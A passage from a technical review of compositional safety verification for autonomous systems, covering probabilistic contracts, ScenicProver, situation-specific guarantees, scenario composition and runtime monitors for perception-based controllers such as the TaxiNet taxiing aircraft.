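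The resulting range of parameter values can be narrower than necessary. In one example from Mertens and colleagues, the rule proves the property for p up to 0.1, whereas a direct analysis of the joined system proves it for p up to 1/9. Another rule concerns monotonicity. If raising p never increases the probability of success in either component, it never does so in the joined system, so checking the largest value of p is enough.

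The 2026 extension lets probabilities vary within sets, such as the interval from 0.1 to 0.9. Confidence intervals in an error table are sets of this kind. Each time the component acts, an imaginary opponent called "nature" picks a value from the set. Mertens and colleagues identify three cases in which the rules for fixed probabilities fail in this setting.

In the first case, nature must make the same choice every time a component is in the same state. In the joined system, the same state of one component occurs with different states of the other, and nature may choose differently for each combination, so checking the component alone does not cover all the choices nature can make.

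The rules also fail for sets that are not convex, which leave out some averages of their members. Suppose a coin lands on heads with probability either 0.2 or 0.8. The statement "if heads has probability at least 0.5, it has probability at least 0.8" is true of the coin alone. In the joined system, the choice between 0.2 and 0.8 can depend on another component's fair coin, which makes the overall probability of heads 0.5 and the statement false.

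The last case involves a common shortcut for joining components, which multiplies the endpoints of their probability intervals. If two coins each land on heads with probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the shortcut allows each of the four outcomes a probability between 0.16 and 0.36. It therefore permits 0.36 for two heads, 0.32 for heads then tails, and 0.16 for each of the other two outcomes. The first coin would then land on heads with probability 0.68, which exceeds its limit of 0.6.

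The rules hold if the sets are convex, nature's choices may depend on the whole history, and joining components keeps the sets convex. These conditions should suit measured error rates. A true error rate is usually a fixed unknown number, so letting it change at every step may make the bound pessimistic but doesn't make it unsafe.

### Tests, proofs and assumptions in one argument

Probabilistic automata require a model of every component. The ScenicProver tool by Vin and colleagues does not, and accepts three kinds of evidence that a component meets its contract:

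- Tests: the tool simulates the system in environments drawn at random from a program in the language Scenic, then calculates a Clopper-Pearson lower bound from the number of passes.
- Proofs: the user supplies a proof in Lean 4 that every trace satisfies the contract, which then has probability 1.
- Assumptions: the user enters a probability and a confidence level, based for example on a manufacturer's specification.

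The tool uses the probability that the assumption implies the guarantee. Its tests run the components inside a simulation of the system, so they sample the right traces, and its output shows how many runs violated the assumption. The tool does not check whether a probability obtained elsewhere describes the same traces. Under the brake contract in the first case study, the car slows by a fixed amount whenever the controller commands full braking. Runs without full braking satisfy this contract automatically, so a supplier whose test cars rarely braked hard could report a high pass rate that reveals little about the brakes.

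For composition, conjunction and merge, ScenicProver combines the probabilities with the union bound and multiplies the confidence levels. It assumes that all the evidence is independent, although one simulation can provide evidence about several contracts. As the chain above shows, dropping this assumption would weaken the guarantee only slightly.

ScenicProver's weak merge joins two contracts for the same component. The merged contract assumes A₁ or A₂ and guarantees G₁ or G₂. If the first contract holds with probability p₁ on traces that satisfy A₁, and the second with probability p₂ on all other traces, the merged contract holds with probability at least

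p₁ · P(A₁) + p₂ · (1 − P(A₁))

The two groups of traces do not overlap, so the combined failure rate is a weighted average of the two rates, not their sum. If the user has proved the first contract and the start of a simulation shows that A₁ holds, the tool counts a pass without running the rest of the simulation, which leaves all its simulation time for the remaining cases. However, if G₁ and G₂ differ, the merged contract doesn't specify which of them holds. Both case studies avoid this by using the same guarantee in both contracts.

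### The braking study

The first study uses the braking system described earlier, which takes the median of a radar, a laser and a camera reading. The car must stay more than 5 metres behind the car in front. The perception contract requires the median to be within 0.1 metres of the true distance. The radar and laser guarantees both apply if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide and the weather is dry. Both conditions hold in 35% of the scenarios, so only the other 65% need testing.

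After eight hours, the method gave a bound of 95.59% for perception. The controller's contract was proved and the user had assumed 99% for the brakes, so the system bound was 95.59 + 99 − 100 = 94.59%, with 99.8% confidence. Testing without the sensor guarantees gave 92.55% for perception and 91.55% for the system. Vin and colleagues call this testing the system as a monolith, although it also uses the controller proof and the brake assumption. With either method, the system bound cannot exceed the 99% assumed for the brakes, however good perception becomes.

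The published counts suggest that most of this improvement came from a lower measured failure rate, not from the time saved. Testing alone found 220 failures in 3,594 valid runs, or 6.1%. The combined method found 197 failures in 3,643 simulations and counted 1,876 more passes without simulation, which gives 3.6%. Both rates are estimates for the same contract in the same scenario, and a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance alone. If testing alone had also found a rate of 3.6%, its system bound would have been about 94.4%, and the combined method would have gained only about 0.2 percentage points.

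Together, the counts imply that perception failed in about 7% of runs under conditions where the sensor guarantees rule out failure. Either the simulated sensors sometimes broke their guarantees, or the two sets of runs differed in some other way. The weak merge can't detect such a problem because it treats these conditions as safe without testing them.

### The drone study and proofs written by AI

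The second study, which gives a cleaner comparison, simulates a drone flying along a wall in the wind. The drone must stay more than 1 metre from the wall and the floor, and must move closer to either one when it is far away. It estimates its position from satellite signals and from a camera combined with motion sensors. The sensor contracts guarantee errors of at most 0.3 metres if satellite reception is good and the horizontal wind is at most 6 metres per second. Another contract covers how well the drone follows commands in moderate wind. All these conditions hold in 53% of the scenarios.

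Neither method found a failure in eight hours. Testing the whole drone produced 1,752 passes and a bound of 99.61% with 99.9% confidence. The combined method simulated 1,738 flights outside the rated conditions and counted another 1,980 as passes without simulating them. The total of 3,718 passes gave a bound of 99.81% at the same confidence. The gain comes entirely from the extra passes, and it depends on the assumed sensor and actuation contracts. For a flight that begins in poor reception or strong wind, the bound is only 99.60%.

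Vin and colleagues wrote the Lean proofs for the braking study by hand, which took considerable time. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote the proofs for the drone study in a few minutes, although the two studies were similarly complex. ScenicProver generates the theorem statements from the contracts and has Lean check the proofs, so it rejects an incorrect proof whoever wrote it. People still have to check that the contracts match their intent. The test results apply only to runs of limited length in the simulator.

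### A separate guarantee for each situation

An average over all conditions can mislead, as with TaxiNet by day and at dusk. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) therefore divide a component's operating conditions into situations, such as "rain at night", and state a separate guarantee for each. These guarantees are conditional probabilities, and a user can average them, weighting each by how often its situation will occur.

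They tested this on an object detector and a large set of driving images. Over all images, the detector found 65% of the people.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The estimates differ slightly from the raw shares because the method starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which matters only when there are few data. For fog at dawn or dusk, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 45%, so even 22 people are enough to show that the detector does much worse in these conditions than on average. A shuttle that drove in such fog 10% of the time and in clear daylight otherwise would detect about 61% of people.

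During operation, a vehicle may be unable to identify its situation with certainty. If it estimates an 80% probability of rain, CUBICS assigns 0.8 of each new success or failure to rain and 0.2 to dry weather. Misidentifying the situation can make a guarantee too optimistic. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled some results from clear days as fog, the estimate for fog rose noticeably because there were few real fog results to outweigh them. Herd and colleagues have applied CUBICS only to single components and leave composition to future work.

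### Joining scenarios into a journey

A journey can also be divided into scenarios, such as a stretch in bright light followed by one in the dark. Watson and colleagues give proof rules for this in their 2025 work. Each statement has an entry condition φ, an exit condition ψ and an error bound ε. It means that if the probabilities of the starting states satisfy φ, an error occurs with probability at most ε, and if none occurs, the probabilities of the final states satisfy ψ. If ψ implies the entry condition of the next scenario, which has bound ε′, the two together have the bound

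1 − (1 − ε)(1 − ε′)

A scenario whose exit condition is the same as its entry condition can repeat k times with the bound 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. The same bound applies to any sequence of k scenarios that all share this condition and ε.

In a small example, the system has two safe states, and each run of the scenario causes an error with probability 0.2 from state 1 and 0.1 from state 2. The condition is that each state has a probability of at most 0.7. The error probability is then at most 0.7 · 0.2 + 0.3 · 0.1 = 0.17. (The paper gives 0.15, which is too low.) The condition still holds after each run without an error, so the probability of an error within ten runs is at most 84.5%. The exact probability from the worst permitted starting distribution is 80.2%.

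For the taxiing aircraft, Watson and colleagues used scenarios of 20 steps and separate error tables for bright and dark images. The next table gives the highest probability of exceeding the position or heading limit if the aircraft has a probability of at least 0.9 of starting on the centre line, pointing straight.

| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Error probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
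| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Average of all images | Average of all images | 30.7% |

A model built from all the images together gives 30.7%, about ten times the figure for a bright taxiway and just over half the figure for a dark one. A dark stretch is also worse at the start than at the end, plausibly because it leaves the aircraft in a poor position for the next stretch.

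The rule for repeated scenarios gives ε = 0.01 for bright stretches, so the bound passes 50% after 69 of them. For any mixture of bright and dark stretches, ε is 0.306, and the bound passes 50% after two. The method also becomes less precise when it allows for every order. In a simplified model of the F1/10 racing car, the bound for any four segments chosen from straights and right turns is 43%. For four right turns in a row, an exact calculation from a good starting position gives 6.9%.

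Computing the exact probability for one known sequence takes little computation once each scenario has a summary. The summaries for the taxiing model took about 80 seconds in total, and the tool can reuse them for any sequence. PRISM took 482 seconds to analyse a single sequence of 64 bright stretches.

### Reusing simulations from separate scenarios

Watson and colleagues' method requires a finite model with an error table for each condition. Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues use only simulated drives (*Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, 2026). They simulate straights, intersections, roundabouts and curves separately, then estimate what would happen on a route that joins them.

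Cars leave a straight at different speeds and angles from those at which the separate intersection tests began, so the method weights the tests to correct for the difference. If 20% of cars leave the straight at high speed but only 10% of the intersection tests started that way, each high-speed test counts twice. The method also carries forward any history the property depends on, such as whether the car has already come close to stopping once. It assumes that the car's current state contains everything else that affects its future behaviour.

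Pomalapally and colleagues evaluated 28 combinations of seven routes and four properties, comparing their estimates with 1,000 direct simulations of each route. The average difference was about 4 percentage points. For the two safety properties, the estimate was higher than the direct result in nine of the ten combinations with a fixed order of scenarios, so the method usually made the car look safer than direct simulation did.

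The largest difference was 0.116, between a composed estimate of 0.426 and a direct simulation result of 0.310. The route was a straight followed by a curve, an intersection and a roundabout in random order, and the property was that the car would at some point steer sharply for three consecutive steps. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute the difference to the joins between scenarios. On a real route, each scenario starts in the state where the last one ended, whereas the separate tests start from their own range of states. Weighting can correct the proportions within that range, but it can't supply starting states that the tests never included. Varying the speeds and headings at the start of the tests makes it less likely that such states are missing.

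The method's advantage is speed. In 15 minutes, it produced on average 14.6 times as many simulated drives as direct simulation, because separate scenarios are short and can serve many routes. Its estimates differed on average by 0.029 from its own results with 1,000 drives per scenario, compared with 0.039 for direct simulation. When the four kinds of scenario had to share the 15 minutes, the differences were 0.038 and 0.039, so the gain came almost entirely from reusing drives. These differences measure how quickly each method converges, not how accurate it is. Unlike the union bound, the composed estimate also has no guaranteed margin of error, so it is better suited to quick feedback during development than to a safety proof.

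## Checking the assumptions while the system runs

The guarantees described so far, whether proved or estimated, depend on conditions that can change once a system is in service. The third premise of the safety argument is that these conditions still hold. A monitor can check some of them while the system runs if its inputs contain the necessary information. Its alarm is useful only if the system can still take a safe action.

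### What a monitor can observe

The easiest assumptions to monitor concern values the system already has. If a controller's contract covers a range of distances and speeds, a program can compare each input with the limits. Checking other assumptions requires a short record of recent data. For example, Li and colleagues cite a safety guarantee by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay that holds if at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. A counter can check this condition.

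The true state is usually hidden, so a monitor can't directly check how far an estimate is from it, but a second sensor can help. If satellite positioning is accurate to within 0.5 metres and differs from the camera's estimate by 2 metres, the camera's estimate is off by at least 1.5 metres. This check assumes that the satellite position is as accurate as claimed.

Checking whether the calibration data were representative takes more than one input. Suppose 10% of the calibration drives took place in the dark. If 20 of the next 100 drives are dark, the data may not have been representative, since chance alone would produce at least that many only about once in 500 times. But by then the system has already made those drives. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* adds that some properties can't be monitored because they depend on future behaviour or take too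 long to evaluate.

Many monitors for perception networks look for unfamiliar inputs instead. One method trains a second network to compress and reconstruct the training images, then rejects any new image that this second network reconstructs badly. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, warn that unfamiliar inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous. They recommend judging a monitor by how well it detects wrong predictions. In their view, monitoring for unfamiliar inputs works when the conditions the system is designed for (its operating domain) are clearly defined and the network is reliable within them. TaxiNet does not meet the second condition, because it puts the heading in the wrong band for 30% of the images in Boeing's data set.

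### What must follow an alarm

One established design, the Simplex architecture, pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler, verified one. When the monitor detects that the high-performance controller's assumptions no longer hold, it switches to the simpler controller, which might brake, hover or abort a landing. A shield is a milder alternative that blocks or changes individual commands.

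The fallback also has a contract, and the monitor has to raise the alarm while that contract's assumption still holds. Suppose the taxiing aircraft responds to an alarm by braking at 2 metres per second squared without steering. From 5 metres per second, it stops within 5²/(2 · 2) = 6.25 metres. If it is pointing 20 degrees outwards, it moves about 2.1 metres sideways while stopping. Braking therefore keeps it on the taxiway if it starts braking 5 metres from the centre line, but not if it starts 7 metres out.

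The fallback also must not depend on the component that just failed. Steering back to the centre line by camera, for example, would use the same estimates that triggered the alarm. Engineers can use tests to choose the alarm threshold, but the 2026 agenda on foundation models points out that a threshold chosen this way comes with no formal guarantee.

### A monitor that uses only estimates

Păsăreanu and colleagues turned the estimates-only assumption they had computed for the taxiing system into a monitor. The monitor checks each estimate before the controller acts on it and aborts the run if the estimate violates the assumption. They used PRISM to confirm that the model with the monitor never violates the position or heading limit.

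The probability of an alarm tends to 1 as the run gets longer, but it rises more slowly for the more accurate of the two network versions compared. The error rates in the published model give an alarm probability of 7.7% within two estimates, 49% within ten and 88% within 30.

None of these alarms are false in the model, where the past estimates determine the true state and the monitor rejects an estimate only if the controller's response would cause a violation. The alarm probability is therefore also the probability that the system would have failed without the monitor. The monitor aborts every run that would have failed, so making runs last longer requires a better network.

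On a real taxiway, a gust could make the monitor lose track of the aircraft and permit a dangerous estimate. The model also ends the run at the alarm, so it doesn't show whether the aircraft could stop in time.

### Rejecting unreliable images

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a check on the network itself in their closed-loop analysis. They used a tool called Prophecy to learn rules about the values of units in three of TaxiNet's last layers from a separate set of 5,554 images. One rule consists of eight conditions on these values, and the network was wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees on all 755 images that met them. The check rejects any image that matches one of the selected rules, and the system then takes another image. The system aborts after ten rejections in a row.

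The check accepted 9,125 of 11,108 images, or 82%. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the published models with and without the check.

| | Without check | With check |
|---|---|---|
| Average position error | 1.19 m | 1.07 m |
| Average heading error | 7.9° | 6.4° |
| Position in correct band | 62% | 66% |
| Heading in correct band | 70% | 76% |
| Leaves taxiway within three moves | 0.91% | 0.40% |
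| Exceeds heading limit within three moves | 1.7% | 0.76% |
| Average number of moves before a violation | 46 | 87 |

The check improves the network's accuracy only modestly but nearly doubles the average length of a run. Leaving the taxiway takes several errors in a row, so the effects of small reductions in each error rate multiply.

The check still misses most errors. It rejected 1,143 of the 3,333 images for which TaxiNet chose the wrong heading band, about a third. It also rejected 840 images for which TaxiNet chose the correct one. The rules concern errors in metres and degrees, and some of those errors don't affect the controller. Ferreira and colleagues suggest designing monitors around the errors that are dangerous for the particular system, as the estimates-only monitor does.

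Aborted runs are very rare in the model. If each image independently has a 17.9% chance of rejection, the probability of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about one in 30 million. The confidence analysis by Păsăreanu and colleagues, which covers three moves, gives abort probabilities of around one in a million.

On a real taxiway, consecutive images are alike. If all the rejections came from glare that lasted longer than ten images, about 18% of attempts to get an estimate would end in an abort. In the model, the aircraft also stays still while the camera tries again. At ten images per second, nine rejected images would take 0.9 seconds, during which a real aircraft would travel 4.5 metres. Trying again does not help if the image shows a kind of object the network never learned. For such cases, Ferreira and colleagues advise against a fallback that relies on getting a better prediction.

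### Combining confidence in several assumptions

Some monitors can only estimate how likely it is that an assumption holds. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) combines such estimates into a confidence that the whole proof applies. The method starts with a system that a reachability tool has proved safe under two assumptions. Each assumption gets a monitor that outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. A monitor is calibrated if, for example, the assumption holds 80% of the times that the monitor outputs 0.8.

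The simplest way to combine two confidences is to multiply them, which is exact if the monitors are perfectly calibrated and the assumptions are independent.

The proof guarantees safety whenever both assumptions hold, so the system is at least as likely to be safe as the assumptions are to hold. If the combined confidence never overstates the probability that the assumptions hold, it therefore never overstates the probability that the system is safe. But it predicts safety accurately only if most violations of the assumptions lead to failure. Otherwise the confidence will be low in many situations that are safe.

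Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. In the mountain-car task, a car had to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps. In the other, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds. Each system had two monitors. One estimated whether the system was in the verified region, which covered starting position and sensor noise for the car, and current position and heading for the underwater vehicle. The other tested whether recent observations fitted the verified model. The car's model assumed the gentler of two possible hills. The underwater vehicle's model was violated when a fin got stuck, which happened in a third of the runs on average. When the assumptions failed, the car still succeeded 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle stayed safe 6% of the time.

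The table shows how well the monitors predicted safety. The calibration error is the average gap between the confidence and how often the system was safe. The ranking score is the probability that a randomly chosen safe moment received higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| | Car: calibration error | Car: ranking score | Underwater vehicle: calibration error | Underwater vehicle: ranking score |
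|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.699 | 0.111 | 0.796 |
| Model monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.674 | 0.239 | 0.659 |
| Product of both | 0.129 | 0.784 | 0.107 | 0.821 |
| Logistic regression on both | 0.129 | 0.764 | 0.079 | 0.829 |

The product of the two monitors' outputs predicted safety better than either monitor alone, and separate teams can develop the monitors. Logistic regression, which fits a formula to past results, needs data recorded from both monitors together. It was better calibrated than the product for the underwater vehicle but not for the car.

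The product was sometimes overconfident. When the researchers grouped its outputs into ten ranges, its confidence in the worst range exceeded the actual frequency of safety by about 18 percentage points for both systems. Retuning the monitors to penalise overconfidence solved this for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed the result for the car, whose model monitor had become more conservative on average but less conservative when its confidence was above 90%. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore suggest using such confidences as an early warning and not to make the final decision about safety. Calibration also assumes that past runs resemble operation, which the monitors do not check.

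### Assumptions that papers leave out

Engineers can't build a monitor for an assumption that nobody has stated. In their November 2025 survey, Li and colleagues sorted the assumptions behind published guarantees into four groups.

| Kind of assumption | Share |
|---|---|
| Modelling, including neural networks | 53.8% |
| External conditions, people, faults and outside tools | 19.0% |
| Physical behaviour, starting states and timing | 18.7% |
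| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Li and colleagues found perception assumptions less often behind safety guarantees than behind guarantees of performance or feasibility, even though perception errors can directly cause accidents. They conclude that papers often leave the link between perception and safety implicit. The few explicit assumptions about neural networks typically concern properties set in training, such as a limit on how fast the output can change. Most papers treat the network as one more mathematical function in the model.

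The exact shares are uncertain. Li and colleagues sorted the assumptions by hand, and they acknowledge that their broad category for system abstractions may include some about sensing. Their search probably also under-represented perception research, and researchers may have left assumptions out of their papers to save space. The survey covers published research, and engineers may check more assumptions in deployed systems. Li and colleagues ask researchers to state limits on sensor noise, missing data and delay, and the lowest acceptable detection rate. A monitor can check for missing data or delay directly, but measuring the detection rate requires knowing what the network missed.

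### When components interpret the same value differently

Even a complete set of contracts can fail if two components interpret a shared value differently. The October 2026 agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* argues this but does not test it experimentally.

The earlier braking example shows how this can happen. The sensor guarantees that its reading m is within 2 metres of the distance d, and the controller assumes an error of at most 3 metres, so the guarantee satisfies the assumption. But suppose d means the distance at the time of measurement in the sensor's contract and the current distance in the controller's. If the reading arrives 0.2 seconds late and the car is approaching at 20 metres per second, the car has moved 4 metres since the measurement. An obstacle now 38 metres away was then 42 metres away, so the reading may be 44. The controller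 brakes fully only at readings of 43 or less, so it doesn't do so here, although its contract requires full braking within 40 metres. Each component works as its designers intended, and a tool that compares only the formulas would find no error.

Foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data for many tasks, make such mismatches harder to notice because they can exchange descriptions in words. Suppose a vision-language model reports that a pedestrian crossing is "clear". The whole crossing may have been visible and empty, or a parked van may have hidden half of it. A planner that treats both cases as empty could drive into a person behind the van. A new version of the model might also start using "clear" for partly hidden crossings, which would break the planner's assumption without changing the written contract.

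The agenda therefore recommends that an interface specify units, coordinates, the time for which a value is valid, its uncertainty and its source. The interface should also be able to report "unknown" explicitly, so that the planner could slow down when the crossing is partly hidden.

These measures can't restore information that the model failed to extract. If the scene description omits a pedestrian, the planner may produce a plan that fits the description but not the actual scene. A monitor that reads only the same description would miss the pedestrian too. It would need an independent source, such as radar, to detect the error.
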